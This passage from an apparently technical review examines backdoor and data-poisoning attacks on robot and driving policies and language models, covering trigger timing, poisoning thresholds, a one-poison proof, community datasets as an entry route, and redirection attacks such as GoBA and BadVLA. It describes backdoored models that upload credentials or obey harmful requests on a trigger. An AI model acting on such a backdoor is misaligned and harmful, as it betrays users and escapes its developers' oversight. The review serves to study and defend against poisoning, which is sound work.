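H = −Σ π(a | o) ln π(a | o)

where the sum runs over the five actions. H is zero when the policy is certain of one action and about 1.61 when it finds all five equally likely. The attacker showed the trigger whenever H was below 0.005 and the preferred action was not gas, until the 100 steps ran out. An entropy that low means the policy gives its preferred action a probability above 99.9%. (The paper's closing discussion speaks of states of high uncertainty, but the method selects the opposite.)

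| Trigger | Mean score, no attack | 100 random steps | 100 confident steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 832.7 ± 12.8 | 795.0 ± 15.1 | −4,731.7 ± 1,178.6 |
| Noise patch | 858.4 ± 9.3 | 842.0 ± 8.3 | 577.4 ± 16.5 |

Each entry is the mean of 100 runs with its standard error. The losses from random timing, 38 and 16 points, are both less than two standard errors of the difference, so they may be due to chance. At many of the randomly chosen steps the car should have been accelerating anyway, and at the others it had time to correct a brief burst of speed.

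When the policy assigns a probability near one to steering left, usually no other action will keep the car on course. If the car accelerates instead, errors compound, and it may not recover even after the triggers stop. The noise patch did less damage, perhaps because it fails more often, and probably most often in states where the policy assigns a high probability to another action.

Under the published rules, a run can lose at most 100 points for time and 100 for leaving the field, so it cannot end much below −200, yet the average score with the red patch was −4,732. The most likely explanation is that runs continued after the car had left the field and lost 100 points at every further step. The standard error is also very large. A split of 82 runs scoring 800 and 18 scoring −30,000 would give almost the same mean and standard error as those in the table. The attack clearly ruined some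 runs, but the average does not show how many. The share of runs in which the car left the track would have been a better measure.

Confidence may not fully explain the damage either. A bend lasts many steps, so the confident moments probably come in bunches, while random ones are scattered. *BAFFLE* (2022), a study of backdoors in datasets for reinforcement learning, found that bunching by itself increases the damage. On three simulated walking robots, 20 consecutive triggered steps reduced performance by 54–65% on average, against 13–28% for 20 steps spread evenly over the run. Kalra and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also testing bunches placed at random times.

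The idea of waiting for a critical moment to attack is older. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) altered the images seen by agents playing five Atari games, but only when an agent strongly preferred one action over another, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle. This did as much harm as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks. They did not tamper with the agents' training.

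### What the attacker would need outside the simulator

The timed attack requires the attacker to read the policy's action probabilities at every step and change the camera image before the policy sees it. Kalra and colleagues call this black-box access because the attacker never inspects the network's parameters, but it is still extensive access to a moving vehicle. An attacker with that access might well be able to alter the motor commands directly, which the study's threat model excludes. Waiting for a visible bend in the road might work nearly as well as reading the probabilities, but the study did not test this.

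A physical trigger would remove the need to break into the camera feed, but it is less reliable than nine identical pixels in the same corner. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, point out that attackers usually cannot edit a car's internal camera input, and that printed patches often stop working when the distance, angle or light changes. They used the movements of other cars as the trigger, again in simulation. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports success on real robot arms with ordinary workshop objects as triggers.

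Car Racing is also an easy target because "gas" is one of only five possible actions, so the attacker can find thousands of frames with exactly the same recorded action. With continuous joint commands, a clean-label attacker would have to settle for a group of similar movements. The study used one game and one small network trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how a large pretrained policy would respond. Action chunking could make the attack stronger or weaker, because a trigger in the image that starts a chunk might corrupt dozens of movements, while one that appears only during the chunk would have no effect. The attack also produces only one action, which is enough to disrupt the policy's behavior but not to redirect it.

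### Whether the study was the first

At least two earlier papers studied dataset poisoning in imitation learning, contrary to the broader of Kalra and colleagues' two claims to be first. *Divide and Repair* (2023) examined imitation learning from demonstrations that an adversary had modified. *BAFFLE* is an even closer precedent because behaviour cloning was one of the nine training methods it attacked. In a simulated lane-keeping task, it put a small white patch in the top left corner of 10% of the images and replaced the recorded actions with harmful ones. The cloned policy scored 400 without the trigger and 207 when the patch appeared for 20 consecutive steps. Kalra and colleagues cite *BAFFLE* as work on reinforcement learning. The attack also raised the recorded rewards of the poisoned examples, but behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so only the patch and the harmful actions affected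 the cloned policy.

The narrower claim, to be the first analysis of clean-label backdoors in behaviour cloning, holds up better. *BAFFLE* changed the actions, as did *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which retrained a steering network to turn right whenever a corner trigger appeared. *BACKDOORL* (2021) used behaviour cloning to plant a backdoor in a game-playing policy, but the attacker ran the training and wrote the losing behaviour into the demonstrations. *Bait and Switch* left the labels correct five years before the Car Racing study, but its billboards fooled a traffic-light classifier rather than a driving policy.

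## One and three poisoned episodes on a low-cost robot arm

The red square in Car Racing works only for an attacker who can change what the camera shows. Bühler and Schutera used a word as the trigger, which anyone giving the robot instructions can supply. After they added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones, a real robot arm failed its task in every test where the instruction contained the word. With one poisoned episode, it still succeeded occasionally. The experiment covers one task, one trigger word and a policy that failed about half the time without any attack, so the size of the effect is not obvious from these results.

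### Set-up and results

Bühler and Schutera used an SO-101, a small 3D-printable arm that costs about €225, according to *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026). Bühler and Schutera also used Hugging Face's open-source software for recording demonstrations and training policies, which the same paper describes.

The task was to pick up a Lego brick and put it down somewhere else. Bühler and Schutera trained SmolVLA on three versions of the dataset, with zero, one and three poisoned episodes. In each poisoned episode, the instruction starts with the trigger word and is paired with the fixed joint position. They tested each policy with ordinary instructions and with instructions that had the trigger word at the front, in the middle or at the end.

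They ran 360 tests on the physical arm. If the tests were split evenly across three policies and four kinds of instruction, each combination had 30 runs, and each policy had 90 runs with the trigger word. The published percentages fit this split, since 27.8% is 25 successes in 90 runs and 6.7% is six in 90. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from these counts.

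| Poisoned episodes | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% (33–67%) | 27.8% (20–38%) |
| 1 | about 50% (33–67%) | 6.7% (3–14%) |
| 3 | about 50% (33–67%) | 0% (0–4%) |

Bühler and Schutera give the last two results with the trigger as 6.7 ± 6.7% and 0.0 ± 0.0%. The margins probably describe the spread between groups of runs. For example, the success rates of three groups of 30 runs with zero, two and four successes have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. A margin of zero therefore doesn't mean the policy can never succeed, since a policy that succeeded 3% of the time would still fail all 90 runs in about one experiment out of 16.

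### How much of the damage the poison caused

The policy trained without poison also did worse when the odd word appeared, falling from about 50% to 27.8%. The poison therefore accounts for only about 21 of the 43 points lost when the policy trained with one poisoned episode fell from 50% to 6.7%. The word itself accounts for the other 22.

The fair comparison is between 27.8% and 6.7%, both measured with the word in the instruction. The 95% interval for the difference is about 10 to 32 percentage points. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

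The word by itself may make the robot's movements worse because of how SmolVLA is trained. Shukor and colleagues kept the language model frozen during training and adjusted only the action expert, a network of about 100 million parameters that turns the language model's output into movements. Training on a single task includes little variety in instructions, so an unfamiliar word changes the action expert's input in a way that no demonstration covered.

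The difference between one and three poisoned episodes is less certain if judged by success alone, since six successes in 90 against none would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The difference in the arm's behaviour is much clearer. After one poisoned episode, the arm still moved plausibly but did not complete the task, while after three it locked into a fixed pose and made no attempt at the brick. An unpoisoned policy might well miss a brick after an odd instruction, but there is no reason for it to hold a single pose for a whole run, so the freezing is the study's clearest evidence of a backdoor.

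A success rate counts both behaviours as failure, so Bühler and Schutera also measured trajectory error, the distance between the arm's movement and a correct one. This shows how far a failed run went wrong, but a larger error does not always mean a more complete takeover, so it has to be read together with a description of what the arm did. For example, if a joint should sweep steadily from 0° to 60° but freezes at 30°, its average error is 15°. If it sweeps from 60° to 0° instead, its average error is 30°, even though it is moving.

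The confidence intervals account only for chance variation between test runs. Two policies trained on the same data can also turn out differently, and Bühler and Schutera had only one policy for each poison count. Kalra and colleagues could average ten training runs per setting because they tested in a simulator. Ten training runs here would have required 3,600 tests on a physical arm. Chance in training is unlikely to produce a frozen pose, so it barely weakens the result for three poisoned episodes. It matters more for the result with one, which rests on a 21-point difference between two imperfect policies.

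### Whether a developer would notice

Success without the trigger word stayed near 50% for all three policies, and Bühler and Schutera conclude that the attack is stealthy in normal operation. They are probably right, since the poisoned episodes apply only to instructions with the word, but 30 runs per policy are a weak test. The difference between two such success rates has a margin of error of about ±24 percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 35% could easily have gone unnoticed. A developer who runs a few dozen tests before deployment could miss such a fall for the same reason.

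A success rate of 50% is also modest for this kind of task. Shukor and colleagues trained SmolVLA to put a Lego brick in a box, using the same type of arm and only 50 demonstrations. It scored 90% when the brick was in a familiar position and 50% in new ones, though their scoring on real robots gave partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. A backdoor is harder to notice in a weak policy because users are accustomed to failures. Disruption is also harder to measure, since the attack can only remove successes that would otherwise have occurred. A better policy might cope with the odd word more easily, which would make the effect of the poison easier to isolate, but it could be either harder or easier to poison.

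### Why so few episodes can be enough

Three wrong episodes out of 323 would normally have little effect. If they had ordinary instructions and the policy learned an average of all the episodes, a joint that should be 60° from the frozen pose would be off by only about 0.6°.

The trigger word prevents this dilution because, like the red square, it never appears in an example that contradicts the false rule. Corrupted examples make up 0.9% of the dataset but 100% of the examples that contain the word.

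The rule is also very simple. When the trigger word is present, the policy has to output the same joint position whatever the cameras show, whereas moving a brick requires finding it in the image and steering the gripper towards it. The word stays in the instruction throughout the run, so it affects every new chunk of actions and, unlike in Car Racing, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a critical moment.

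Training also uses each episode many times. Shukor and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA for 200,000 steps on real tasks and say that far fewer would be enough. If training runs for 20,000 steps with 64 examples in each, and all episodes are equally long, it draws 1.28 million examples. About 11,900 of these come from the three poisoned episodes, and about 45% of the steps include at least one poisoned example. A single poisoned episode would supply about 4,000 examples and appear in 18% of the steps.

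Those 4,000 examples all come from one recording, which may explain why the arm did not freeze after one poisoned episode. The policy can fit that recording by associating the pose with the exact position of the brick and the light in the room, without relying on the word. Three recordings differ in such details but have the word in common. The effect could also come from three times as much training on the pose. Training on three copies of the same poisoned episode would help distinguish these explanations.

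The trigger word worked in the middle and at the end of the instruction, although it was at the front in every poisoned episode, so the policy had evidently not just memorised one complete sentence. But with a single trigger word, it is hard to know how specific the backdoor is. The policy may have learned to associate the fixed pose with this word, or with any strange word. If any strange word works, the attacker has less control, but an innocent user's typing error could also freeze the arm. Testing the poisoned policies with other nonsense words would show which association they learned.

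Bühler and Schutera trained in two stages, which also limits how well their numbers generalize. Neural networks tend to retain best what they learned last, so a poisoned episode's influence can depend on when the policy trains on it as well as on its share of the data. Training on one mixed dataset in a single run might require more or fewer poisoned episodes for the same effect.

For comparison, *State Backdoor* attacked SmolVLA and four other models on the same type of arm with a poisoning rate of 10%, about ten demonstrations per task. It also tested other rates, so 10% is not necessarily the minimum. Its trigger was a starting position, and some clean episodes presumably start close to it. Bühler and Schutera may have needed so few episodes partly because their trigger was a word that never occurs in clean data, which makes it easier to distinguish.

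### Community datasets as a way in

For low-cost arms, the obvious way for a poisoned episode to get into someone's training data is through the public recordings on Hugging Face, which also supplied SmolVLA's pretraining data. Cadene and colleagues counted more than 16,000 datasets from over 2,200 contributors in September 2025. They list 9,126 datasets with about 137,000 episodes for the SO-101 and its predecessor, the SO-100.

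Hugging Face (2026) reports that the number of robotics datasets on its site rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, which made robotics the largest category. *Survey* (2026), a developer's blog post, found 264,338 episodes for the two arms in August 2026. It counted 5,684 datasets, fewer than Cadene and colleagues had found a year earlier, so the two counts must have used different criteria. Its episode total also includes simulated episodes, about 11,000 of them in one dataset.

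Developers select training data for large models from this supply. Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* contains 50,622 episodes in 791 datasets from 235 contributors and is more than twice the size of SmolVLA's pretraining data. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,059 episodes in 1,222 datasets from 377 users to train a VLA model at the Allen Institute for AI.

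These collections are checked for faults, not for tampering. Hugging Face began with 851 datasets for its collection, removed those with missing videos or unusable data types, and repaired 16 that had failed to convert to the right format. The checklist for contributors in Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025) lists two camera views, steady video, stable lighting and a clear description of the task. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site also scans every uploaded file for malware. A poisoned episode can pass all of these checks because it is a valid recording in the correct format and contains no harmful code.

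The list of SmolVLA's pretraining datasets gives some idea of how much faulty data gets into training data. At least ten of the datasets have names ending in "anomaly", and each has a counterpart ending in "expert". The names suggest that the contributor deliberately recorded faulty performances for comparison. Nothing indicates malice, and anyone could read the labels. If the names are accurate, a policy that learns by imitating demonstrations was trained on some that show the task done wrong.

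Fang and colleagues used a stricter filter. They checked the structure of each dataset, removed recordings of evaluation runs, checked licences, and calculated a quality score from three sampled episodes. A dataset passed if its average score exceeded a threshold based on datasets that people had inspected. This should catch a dataset that mostly shows frozen arms, but it is much less likely to catch a few bad episodes among many good ones. If three of a dataset's 50 episodes are poisoned, a random sample of three has a 17% chance of including at least one of them, and even then the dataset may pass.

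Preparing these collections can also involve rewriting the instructions, which may remove a trigger word. The rewriting is done because many contributors leave the instruction blank or enter something like "task desc". Shukor and colleagues gave an image-and-language model sample frames from each dataset and the original instruction, and had it write a new instruction of at most 30 characters. Fang and colleagues did the same with a larger model. The new instruction would probably omit a nonsense word, but the model could also copy the word from the original, and neither team tested this. Rewriting instructions does not remove triggers in the images or in the position of the arm.

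### The projection to 230 episodes

Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes in a dataset like the one used to train SmolVLA, which has 22,900 episodes. They use a poisoning rate of 1%, rounded up slightly from their experiment, where the exact ratio of three to 320 would give 215. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that the share of poisoned episodes needed stays the same as the dataset grows.

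A contribution of 230 episodes would not be large. At the average length of SmolVLA's pretraining episodes, it would be about an hour of video. Contributors to Hugging Face's newer collection supplied an average of 215 episodes each, so 1% of that collection, about 500 episodes, would be the work of two or three such contributors.

The estimate could be too high. In some experiments on language models, the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. The number of times SmolVLA's pretraining repeated each frame does not rule out a similar result here. It drew 51.2 million examples from 10.6 million frames, so it used each frame about five times. Three poisoned episodes of average length would have supplied about 6,700 examples, over half the number of poisoned examples in the 20,000-step fine-tuning run above.

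It could also be far too low. Bühler and Schutera's policy had to connect the word with a pose on one arm, in one task. In a large collection, the same rule has to hold across hundreds of rooms, camera positions and tasks. Strange instructions are common there, so an odd word stands out less. Rewriting the instructions may remove the word, and later fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor before the robot starts work.

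The experiment is closer to the situation of a hobbyist who downloads a few hundred episodes of one task and trains on them directly. In that case, no curator rewrites the instructions, and the training set is about as small as the one in the experiment. A single upload could supply all three bad episodes.

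## Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Bühler and Schutera's projection of 230 poisoned episodes assumes that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. If a fixed number is enough, the three episodes that froze their arm would also work in a pool of 22,900. Collecting ten times as many clean demonstrations would force the attacker to supply ten times as many poisoned ones if the share matters, but would give no protection if only the number does. In that case, each new contributor would also be another chance for someone to slip in three poisoned episodes.

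Papers on poisoning usually report the share of examples that are poisoned. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) criticised this practice in research on image classifiers in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. They found that poisoning the same percentage of a dataset can succeed at very different rates depending on the dataset's size.

### A proof that one example can be enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor. In earlier proofs, the attacker had to either poison a substantial share of the data or know every clean example. Here the attacker has not seen any of the clean data, but knows the number of clean examples, the maximum size of an input, the range of the model's outputs, and the training method with its settings.

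The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds up the results. If the total, f·x, is zero or more, it chooses class 1, and otherwise class −1. Training looks for the weights f that minimise

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

where y is the correct class. The sum penalises each example whose total does not reach at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The first term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and the constant C sets how much the examples count in comparison.

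The attacker picks a random direction in input space and adds one example of length r in that direction to the training data, with the label 1. The attacker later adds a multiple of this example, the trigger, to an ordinary input. Suppose the trained classifier gives the poisoned example a score of at least 1 and never gives a clean input a score below −B. Adding B times the poisoned example to any clean input then raises its score by at least B, to zero or more, so the classifier chooses class 1.

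The classifier is certain to learn the poisoned example if

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the number of clean examples and R is the length of the longest one. The number τ measures how closely the clean examples align with the poisoned direction. It is an upper limit on the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between that direction and any clean example, so τ is zero if all the clean examples are perpendicular to that direction.

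The proof compares the forces that act on the weights during training. As long as the poisoned example's total is below 1, it pulls the weights towards itself with strength Cr². Each clean example can pull the other way with a strength of at most CτRr, and regularisation contributes less than 1. If

Cr² > CnτRr + 1

the poisoned example wins, which means that the loss can still fall and training has not reached its minimum. Solving this inequality for r gives the condition above.

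### How large the poisoned example has to be

Suppose the longest of 1,000 clean examples has length 1, and C is 1. If each input consists of 10,000 numbers, as in a 100 × 100 greyscale image, a random direction has a 99% chance of satisfying τ = 0.044 for all 1,000 examples. Then nτR is 44 and r must exceed 44.02, so the poisoned example has to be about 44 times as long as the longest clean one. An image of that length is normally impossible because pixel values have a maximum, and a simple range check would reject a joint angle that large.

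More clean data does give protection in this case. With 10,000 clean examples and the same τ, the minimum length rises to 440. The attacker still needs only one example, but it must be longer when the dataset is larger.

If no clean example has any component in the poisoned direction, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. With C = 1, a length just above 1 is enough, whatever the size of the dataset. A pixel that is black in every clean image is one such direction. The clean data does not affect that pixel's weight, so the poisoned example alone determines it. The poisoned classifier also classifies clean data exactly as an unpoisoned one does, so tests on clean data cannot reveal the backdoor.

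The number of clean examples has no effect here partly because this loss adds up the penalties, whereas behaviour cloning normally averages them. With an average and regularisation of a fixed strength λ, C equals 1/(λn) and the minimum length becomes √(λn). If λ is 0.0001, that is about 0.3 for 1,000 examples and 10 for a million. Several copies of the poisoned example would lower the minimum, which depends on their share of the data. The share therefore still matters even when the poison uses a direction that clean data never uses, though its effect is weak when regularisation is weak.

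Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets, including spam messages, handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that poisoned examples could work even when they were much smaller than the general condition requires. On three of the datasets, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. The proof assumes that every clean example counteracts the poison as strongly as possible, but in real data many of these effects cancel each other out. The trigger could still be conspicuous. For the small photographs, it was about four times as long as the longest clean image.

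The result for neural networks also assumes that the networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and have very wide layers whose weights change only a little in training. The networks must also have no constant offsets, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the attacker can enlarge the trigger until it outweighs the rest of the input. Large robot policies do not meet these assumptions. The study also does not consider whether a check of the data would catch the single poisoned example.

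The theorem helps explain why a trigger that never occurs in clean data needs so little poison. If a policy received its instruction as a list with one entry for every possible word, the entry for Bühler and Schutera's trigger word would be zero in all 320 clean episodes, so τ would be zero. But SmolVLA's language model represents an unfamiliar word with features that it also uses for familiar ones. An unpoisoned linear classifier would ignore a direction that its training data never used, whereas even the unpoisoned policy did worse when the trigger word appeared. The word is therefore not a completely unused direction, and clean demonstrations may offer some resistance to the poison.

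### 250 documents in language models

The main experimental evidence for a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination three times.

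A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test this, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

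With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. This 22-fold difference in share had little effect on the result.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have compensated for the dilution. The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because the model stays the same. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to the results gives the attack's success rate as

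0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit equally well, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, had a much larger effect. The team also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. At the highest learning-rate setting, the attack needed about 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, compared with 90 at a sixteenth of that rate.

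The experiment shows that unrelated clean data hardly weakens the backdoor, but closely related clean data might do more. Most of the clean examples added to Llama's training were harmless instructions that had little to do with the backdoor. The clean examples closest to the poisoned ones were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. The team always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples, so the experiment did not test whether a larger share of them would weaken the backdoor.

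The order of the training data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came first and clean fine-tuning followed, the backdoor's success rate fell nearly to zero after 100,000 clean examples. The same amount of clean data barely weakens the backdoor when it is mixed in with the poisoned examples.

### Later tests with more complicated behaviour

Two studies from 2026 tested backdoors that make a language model take an action on a computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. In 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

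The number of poisoned conversations again predicted success better than their share did. No model trained on fewer than 750 of them learned the backdoor reliably, even when they made up almost half of the data. This supports the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The number needed was far higher than the 30 or so for Llama, perhaps because the clean conversations closely resembled the poisoned ones except for the date.

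Clean data also helped the attacker hide the backdoor. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, the model often performed the upload without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easy to find. Pallakonda and colleagues found that chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned conversations had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

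Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) challenge the figure of 250 more strongly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each model further on clean data to make it an agent that runs commands. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With 250 poisoned documents, no attack succeeded at any model size. With 2,500, attacks succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts.

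With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents predicted the success rate, which was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These are single runs, and repeated runs at a higher poisoning rate varied widely, so chance may explain much of the difference. With an ordinary-looking trigger and poison at 0.1% of the text, about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts. The backdoor had to survive a long period of clean training, unlike in Souly and colleagues' main experiment.

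Poisoning without a trigger follows a different pattern. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the damage to a language model's performance on ordinary text grew approximately as a power of the poisoned share. In the example of the gripper above the mug, the error also depended on the share of bad values.

### What carries over to robots

The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not carry over to robot learning. A typical fine-tuning set contains only 50 demonstrations, and Bühler and Schutera needed only three poisoned ones. A document and a demonstration are also very different units.

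Whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as a robot dataset grows may depend on how long the developer trains. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for one pass over the data, so the model saw each poisoned example once, however much clean data there was. Robot policies usually train for many passes. *State Backdoor*, for example, used 200,000 training steps on 100 half-minute recordings per task. At 30 images per second and 64 examples per step, that would be about 140 passes.

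Developers often fix the number of training steps in advance. In a run of 20,000 steps with 64 examples each, three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones supply about 11,900 training examples. If the developer collects 3,200 clean episodes but keeps the same number of steps, the three poisoned episodes supply only about 1,200. If the developer instead trains ten times as long, to keep the same number of passes over the data, the poisoned episodes again supply about 12,000.

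One hypothesis is that a backdoor depends on how often the policy trains on poisoned examples. If so, their share matters when the number of training steps is fixed, and their count matters when the number of passes through the dataset is fixed. Adding clean demonstrations would then help only if the developer did not also train for longer. The language-model results are compatible with this hypothesis. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison, because each poisoned example was less effective when a step contained more of them.

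Robot policies could be easier to disrupt than the language-model results suggest because their actions are continuous. A language model that has only partly learned a backdoor may still select the normal word, but a robot policy that has partly learned to move towards a fixed pose can send the gripper two centimetres off course, enough to miss a brick. The attacker might therefore need fewer examples to make the robot fail than to make it freeze, which is consistent with the single poisoned episode that lowered success without locking the arm.

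Closed-loop control also gives a weak backdoor more opportunities to cause an error. If a trigger word stays in the instruction for 20 action chunks and has an independent 10% chance of spoiling each one, at least one chunk goes wrong in 88% of runs. In practice, the chances may not be independent. In one of the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the trigger worked in 1.8% of single attempts. If attempts had been independent, 44% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Some prompts were evidently much more vulnerable than others, and the same could be true of a robot's starting positions.

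Redirection is harder for the attacker, because the policy has to follow the attacker's task through all 20 chunks. Even with a 90% chance of doing so at each chunk, it would complete the task in only 12% of runs. The policy therefore has to learn the attacker's behaviour much more thoroughly, and clean data may interfere with that learning. Huang and colleagues measured this interference in a VLA model with 1% poisoned data. During ordinary mixed training, the updates from clean and poisoned demonstrations conflicted in 68% of comparisons. By controlling the training, they reduced the conflict to 38%, and the share of runs that completed the attacker's task rose from 69% to 86%. They used only one dataset size, so the results do not show how the interference changes as clean data accumulates.

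### An experiment that would decide it

No published robot study appears to have varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed. Bühler and Schutera kept 320 clean episodes and varied the number of poisoned ones. Kalra and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a single driving dataset. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested shares of 2%, 4% and 10% and found that redirection tended to succeed more often as the share rose. In these experiments, the number and the share rose together, so the results cannot separate their effects.

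The missing experiment would be practical in a simulator. Researchers could prepare sets of 50, 200 and 800 clean demonstrations of the same tasks and add three poisoned demonstrations to each. To hold the share at 5.7% instead, they could add 12 poisoned demonstrations to a second copy of the 200-demonstration set and 48 to a second copy of the 800-demonstration set. They would also need to train an unpoisoned policy at each size to measure how much harm the trigger does without poisoning.

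They should train on each of the two larger sets in two ways, with the same number of steps as for the smallest set and with the same number of passes through the data. With ten training runs per condition, to average out the kind of variation Pallakonda and colleagues saw, the experiment would take 140 runs.

If three poisoned demonstrations work equally well at every size under both schedules, the number matters, and collecting more clean data gives no protection over this range. If they become less effective only when the number of steps is fixed, their effect depends on how often the policy trains on them. If they become less effective under both schedules while the constant 5.7% keeps working, the share matters, and Bühler and Schutera's way of scaling up their result is reasonable. The answer could differ between disruption and redirection, so the researchers should test a frozen pose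 and a substitute task separately. They could also repeat the test with clean demonstrations of unrelated tasks, which is closer to pooling public recordings, as a developer might.

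## Making a robot carry out a different task

Making a robot fail takes far fewer poisoned demonstrations than making it complete a task the attacker chose. Huang and colleagues measured both outcomes in the LIBERO simulator with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. They tested two earlier attacks, GoBA (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*) and BackdoorVLA (*AttackVLA*). With the trigger present, the robot failed its proper task in about 80% of runs but completed the attacker's task in only about 15%. Huang and colleagues' own method raised the completion rate for the attacker's task to 78%, but it assumes the attacker also controls the fine-tuning.

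### Where redirected runs break down

Suppose the instruction names a bowl, but the attacker wants the robot to put a cup on a plate. A single bad movement can be enough to make the robot fail the task with the bowl, whereas the attacker's task succeeds only if the robot completes every stage correctly.

To find out where redirection fails, Huang and colleagues split 500 triggered runs into five stages: approach, grasp, lift, release and stable placement. The approach counted as complete once the gripper was within 8 cm of the cup. Stable placement required the cup to stay nearly motionless on the plate, close to its centre, for 12 consecutive steps. The policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts chunks of continuous actions.

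With both earlier attacks, the robot nearly always approached the cup, so the policy had learned to respond to the trigger, but the robot often failed at later steps. Under GoBA, at least 57% of runs lifted the cup, but the share fell by 50 percentage points between lifting and release, and only 7.6% of runs ended in stable placement. Under BackdoorVLA, about 60% of runs reached release and 14.8% reached stable placement.

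If a robot told to move the bowl goes for the cup and drops it, the attack has disrupted the assigned task but has not made the robot carry out a different one.

### Disruption without a second task to learn

*BadVLA* (May 2025), the first dedicated backdoor attack on VLA models, does not teach the robot a second task. The attacker controls the training, which has two stages. In the first stage, the attacker trains the image encoder to produce very different features when the trigger is in view and unchanged features when it is not. The similarity between an image's features with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means identical direction. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the encoder and trains the rest of the policy on clean data only.

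When the trigger appears, the rest of the policy receives features unlike any it has trained on. The arm starts along its normal path, then drifts until it misses the object, mostly because small errors compound. A poisoning rate has little meaning here because the attacker makes triggered copies of the training images and changes the training objective.

When the trigger was a small block of pixels, OpenVLA variants completed 95–97% of LIBERO tasks without it and none with it. In the same study, a comparison policy trained with plain data poisoning, which paired the trigger with random actions, failed every task even without the trigger.

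Random actions are probably a poor choice of poison. *State Backdoor*, published in January 2026, instead reversed the sign of every recorded movement, so the arm moves left where it should move right. SmolVLA trained on these reversed actions for a pick-and-place task succeeded in 92.1% of clean runs and failed in 91.4% of triggered ones. With random actions, it succeeded in 79.3% of clean runs and failed in 75.6% of triggered ones. Reversed movements are easier to learn because they are consistent from one demonstration to the next.

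*State Backdoor* poisoned 10% of the data and let the victim do the training, but the attacker later needs physical access to set the arm's starting position. The paper suggests that a maintenance technician could do this during calibration. The goal is still disruption, because the attack makes the arm perform all its movements backwards, which does not complete any other task.

### Redirection by supplying demonstrations

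GoBA (October 2025) redirects the robot with poisoned data alone. People used the simulator to record demonstrations in which the arm picks up a box with a toxic-material label and puts it on the right side of the table. The instruction still names the original task, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The box is both the trigger and the object the attacker wants the robot to move.

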